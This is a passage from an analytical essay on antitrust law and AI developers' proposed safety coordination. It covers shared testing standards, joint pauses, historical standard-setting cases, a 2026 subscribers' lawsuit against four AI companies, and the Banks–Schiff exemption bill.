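Sharing methods is the easiest case, because each company still decides for itself what to do with them. The danger is that a company explaining how it tested its next model may also reveal what the model can do and when it will go on sale, which could lead its rivals to relax or speed up. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale, and Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been one reason.

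A common test carries more risk because the companies that write it can use it against competitors. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, a set of safety rules written by a private association and adopted into law by many state and local governments. A maker of plastic tubing for electrical wires asked the association to approve its product. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers said plastic was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court let the antitrust verdict against Allied Tube stand. The Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgment and a fair process keeps interested companies from biasing the result.

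AI developers could bias a test in similar ways. If the companies setting a standard all sold access through their own servers, they could require live monitoring of users, which nobody can provide for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. There may be good safety reasons for that requirement, but a court would be more likely to accept those reasons if academics, customers and open-weight developers had helped to write the test.

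A joint minimum testing period is harder to classify. It resembles a quality standard, but it is also an agreement about when companies may sell. In the 1980s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged Detroit-area car dealers who had agreed to close their showrooms in the evenings and on Saturdays. A federal appeals court agreed with the FTC in 1992 that this illegally restrained trade, even though each dealer still set its own prices.

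The companies would face less antitrust risk if they agreed on what to test instead of how long to take. For example, each could promise that its safeguards would withstand ten hours of expert attack. A company that finished early could launch early, so the agreement would restrict competition less. But it would do less to curb the race, because B could still launch first by finishing the same tests sooner. The companies could defend a fixed testing period more easily if they could show that good tests take that long.

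An agreement to hold back a finished model is riskier still. Felstead discusses a scheme in which all developers would pause after one found a dangerous capability. It might be the most useful safety measure available, but courts could see it as an agreement to restrict output, a classic offense under the Sherman Act. OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it could raise the same problem, because the rival would have to agree to the help.

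In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association over an agreement about pollution controls. The companies had presented their joint work as research for the public good. The complaint alleged that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing the equipment, and had also agreed on when to install it. They allegedly planned to tell California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models, then fitted them to 1966 models after the state approved devices from outside suppliers. The companies settled later in 1969, admitting nothing but accepting a court decree that barred such agreements.

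The case never went to trial, so it did not create a binding rule for later courts. The carmakers were also accused of delaying a safety improvement, while AI developers would be delaying a product to make it safer. Still, both agreements would have rivals decide together when a technology reached the public, and outsiders would have trouble checking their reasons. The carmakers' excuse was exposed only because somebody outside the agreement built the device.

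A group that punishes outsiders runs the greatest risk. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly refused to approve its burner, and that gas suppliers in the association would not provide gas to anyone who used it. The Supreme Court held that this would be automatically illegal (illegal per se) if true. Later decisions limited the automatic rule mainly to groups with market power or control over something competitors need. Advanced chips would probably count as something competitors need. If Nvidia and the leading developers agreed to deny chips to a company that skipped their tests, the company would have a strong case. Nvidia would be safer setting that condition on its own.

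### A floor is safer than a ceiling

European law has a similar ban in Article 101 of the EU's main treaty, and the European Commission has used it against companies that agreed on how clean their products would be. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler also took part but paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The three companies had met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, so each knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required.

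The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for holding back technical development, and it reduced the fines for that reason. It did not object to some of the carmakers' cooperation, such as agreeing on a standard opening for the fluid tank.

The carmakers had agreed on a maximum, while a testing standard is meant to set a minimum. But a minimum can become a maximum if the companies also agree, even informally, not to exceed it. Suppose all the developers promise at least 20 business days of testing. If one then plans 40 days and advertises this to customers, the others have to respond, and competition on safety continues. If the others persuade it to stay at 20, they have done much the same as the carmakers. An agreement should therefore say explicitly that each company may test for longer and publicize it.

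European law also has a written exception. Under Article 101(3), an agreement that restricts competition is legal if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that isn't indispensable.
- It does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

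In 1999 the Commission applied this exception to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing the least efficient models. The agreement set a minimum standard for nearly the whole industry, since its members accounted for more than 95 percent of European sales. The Commission counted both customers' savings on electricity and the environmental benefit, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

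AI developers would find it harder to quantify the benefits of an agreement, since nobody can calculate how many disasters a month of testing prevents. They would also have to judge for themselves whether they met the four conditions, and they would risk a fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover if they were wrong. An American exemption would not protect them from that fine.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

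On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing development. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day, though Altman did not think the companies needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

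Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the chief executives' exchange amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paid subscribers in the country. They also cite as evidence a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

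The plaintiffs object to what the complaint calls a "shortcut", in which the companies replace individual responsibility with collective restraint. They accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

The claims are still only allegations, and federal class actions of this kind usually take many months to reach a first ruling. The plaintiffs must show that an agreement existed. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that suggest one, and similar behavior by rivals is not enough. Four executives who publicly favor the same idea may simply share an opinion. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, which will be difficult unless development slowed.

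A written testing agreement would remove the first of these problems for future plaintiffs. The companies have already signed one document together, the White House Accord, but it restrains competition very little because it doesn't limit their speed or release dates. The part most open to an antitrust challenge may be the regular meetings at which the companies are to set standards. Gan mentions a law firm's warning that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, even though the commitments are about safety.

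President Trump's signature on the accord doesn't make it legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials had known about and approved their joint program to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court said that informal approval gave them no immunity. A later administration, a state attorney general or a group of customers could sue over an agreement this White House encouraged.

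### What the government could do short of an exemption

Several existing procedures reduce the risk without changing the law. A statutory exemption or a government testing requirement would go further.

| Way out | Who could still sue | Would it cover a joint delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter | Customers, states and the FTC | Perhaps, for the specific plan it describes |
| New agency guidelines | Anyone | Only if the agencies say so |
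| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Anyone, but usually for single damages | No |
| Proposed exemption | Anyone, but the companies win if they prove their purpose | Yes, after notice |
| Government testing requirement | Nobody, over compliance itself | No agreement needed |

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. This suits a joint testing standard because the department can examine the standard's text. But the letter doesn't bind anyone else, so the subscribers could have sued anyway. Reviews can also be slow. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department and the FTC promised to answer urgent requests within seven days, and they could do the same for AI.

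General guidelines would help companies that haven't settled on a plan. In 2000, the two agencies published guidelines on cooperation between competitors, including "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to do harm. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. By July 2026 the agencies were working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to cover AI safety.

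The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives stronger protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government in time, a plaintiff who wins can collect only actual damages, so the $180 million award in the earlier example would fall to $60 million. The act could cover joint work on new tests but not a shared pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to allow such restrictions if they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and stay open to review.

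Since 2004 the act has also covered standards bodies. To qualify, a body must be open, balance different interests, work by consensus and let people appeal. A group of leading developers would not meet those conditions unless it gave outsiders a real say. The act protects the standards body but not the companies that take part in its work, so a developer that packed a meeting, as the steel makers did, could still have to pay triple damages.

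### The bill to exempt safety agreements

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 to create an antitrust exemption. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents it mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage. A Google executive supported it as a way to share threat intelligence and work together on standards and benchmarks.

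Besides addressing espionage, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lets companies share information and help each other with serious AI risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over a model. It also lets them agree to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI to reduce those risks. A joint minimum testing period would probably qualify, but only for the risks the act lists, so an agreement to test whether chatbots harm teenagers would not be protected.

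Companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the danger and of the restriction they planned. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action had another purpose. A few emails about saving money could be enough to fail this strict test. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall danger.

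The bill has some surprising gaps. Companies need only give notice, so they could begin the next day without approval, and their agreement would have no expiry date. The bill forbids the government to release the notice to the public. The sponsors say the bill explicitly rules out price-fixing and boycotts, but the clause that does so refers only to the first part, on sharing information. A boycott disguised as a limit on deployment would therefore lose the exemption only if it failed the purpose test. The second part also covers agreements to limit "testing, or evaluation". That may be justified, since some tests are dangerous, but it would be odd if a safety exemption helped companies agree to test less.

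Schiff and Banks also filed an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill (SA 6561 in the Congressional Record). Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in that bill.

### Is the legal risk overstated?

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes already offer different degrees of protection. Altman's reply to Amodei suggests the same. Most of what a good testing standard needs, such as common methods, shared tests and an independent body to run them, carries fairly little antitrust risk. Companies may also use antitrust law as an excuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports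 the Banks–Schiff bill, said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November 2026 survey also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. Several thought the rule of reason could already separate real safety work from collusion, and some recommended review letters. One respondent asked for prompt answers, and another doubted that today's agencies could do the job. The survey is useful for its arguments, but it doesn't show how common those views are in the profession, because the Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and published only a selection of unnamed replies.

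Felstead replies that fear of being sued can stop companies from cooperating even if they would win in court. A lawsuit is expensive and distracting, and it gives plaintiffs access to internal documents. The September suit supports this, since it followed a public essay and a few friendly responses. A review letter should be enough to reassure a company's lawyers about shared methods and common tests, but no letter can remove the more serious risk that a joint delay carries.

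### Would an exemption shelter collusion?

Opponents of an exemption suspect that developers have ordinary commercial reasons for wanting less competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". One expert on the Chamber's panel pointed to a long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

An agreement to slow down could be profitable. Suppose four developers each plan to spend $5 billion on their next model, and each expects to keep its current market share. If they all postpone the work for a year, each keeps its $5 billion for another year and loses few customers, because no competitor offers a better model. The developers would therefore have a motive to find a danger that justified the delay.

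A testing standard creates less of this temptation. A developer has already paid to train the model it is testing, and it earns nothing from the model while it waits. Congress could therefore reduce the danger of collusion by exempting agreements to test before release but not agreements to slow research. The Banks–Schiff bill covers both. A narrower exemption would give up some safety benefits, because speed causes most of the harm in Gan's model. Gan supports treating safety and pacing rules differently from deals on price or output, but doesn't claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless.

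The Trump administration has sided with the sceptics. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April 2026 that he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September FTC Chair Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. By October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted to keep new competitors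 out.

Ferguson's suspicion isn't entirely fair, because a company that fears a race has good reason to want either remedy. But the administration's position makes it risky for developers to delay jointly and hope nobody sues.

### Requiring the tests by law

If the government sets the test, each developer is obeying the law, and there is no agreement among them to challenge. In June 2026 Amodei also called for mandatory testing for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). One of the Chamber's experts likewise preferred regulation in advance to any exemption, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not make AI safe on their own.

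Developers can lobby together for such a law. Since a 1961 case about railroads that campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act doesn't punish competitors for jointly asking the government to act, even if they hope to hurt a rival. This protection didn't cover the steel makers in *Allied Tube*, because they had manipulated a private association instead of petitioning a legislature.

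A legal requirement can still raise antitrust problems if the government leaves the details to the industry. Private companies that regulate their own market on a state's behalf are exempt from federal antitrust law only if the state clearly intends to displace competition and actively supervises what they do. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which was controlled by practicing dentists and had driven cheaper teeth-whiteners out of business without state supervision. If California let leading developers write its testing standard, a state official would have to review the standard and be able to reject it. The brokerage industry's regulator, which Hassabis proposed as a model for AI, already has such a supervisor, because the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most of its rules.
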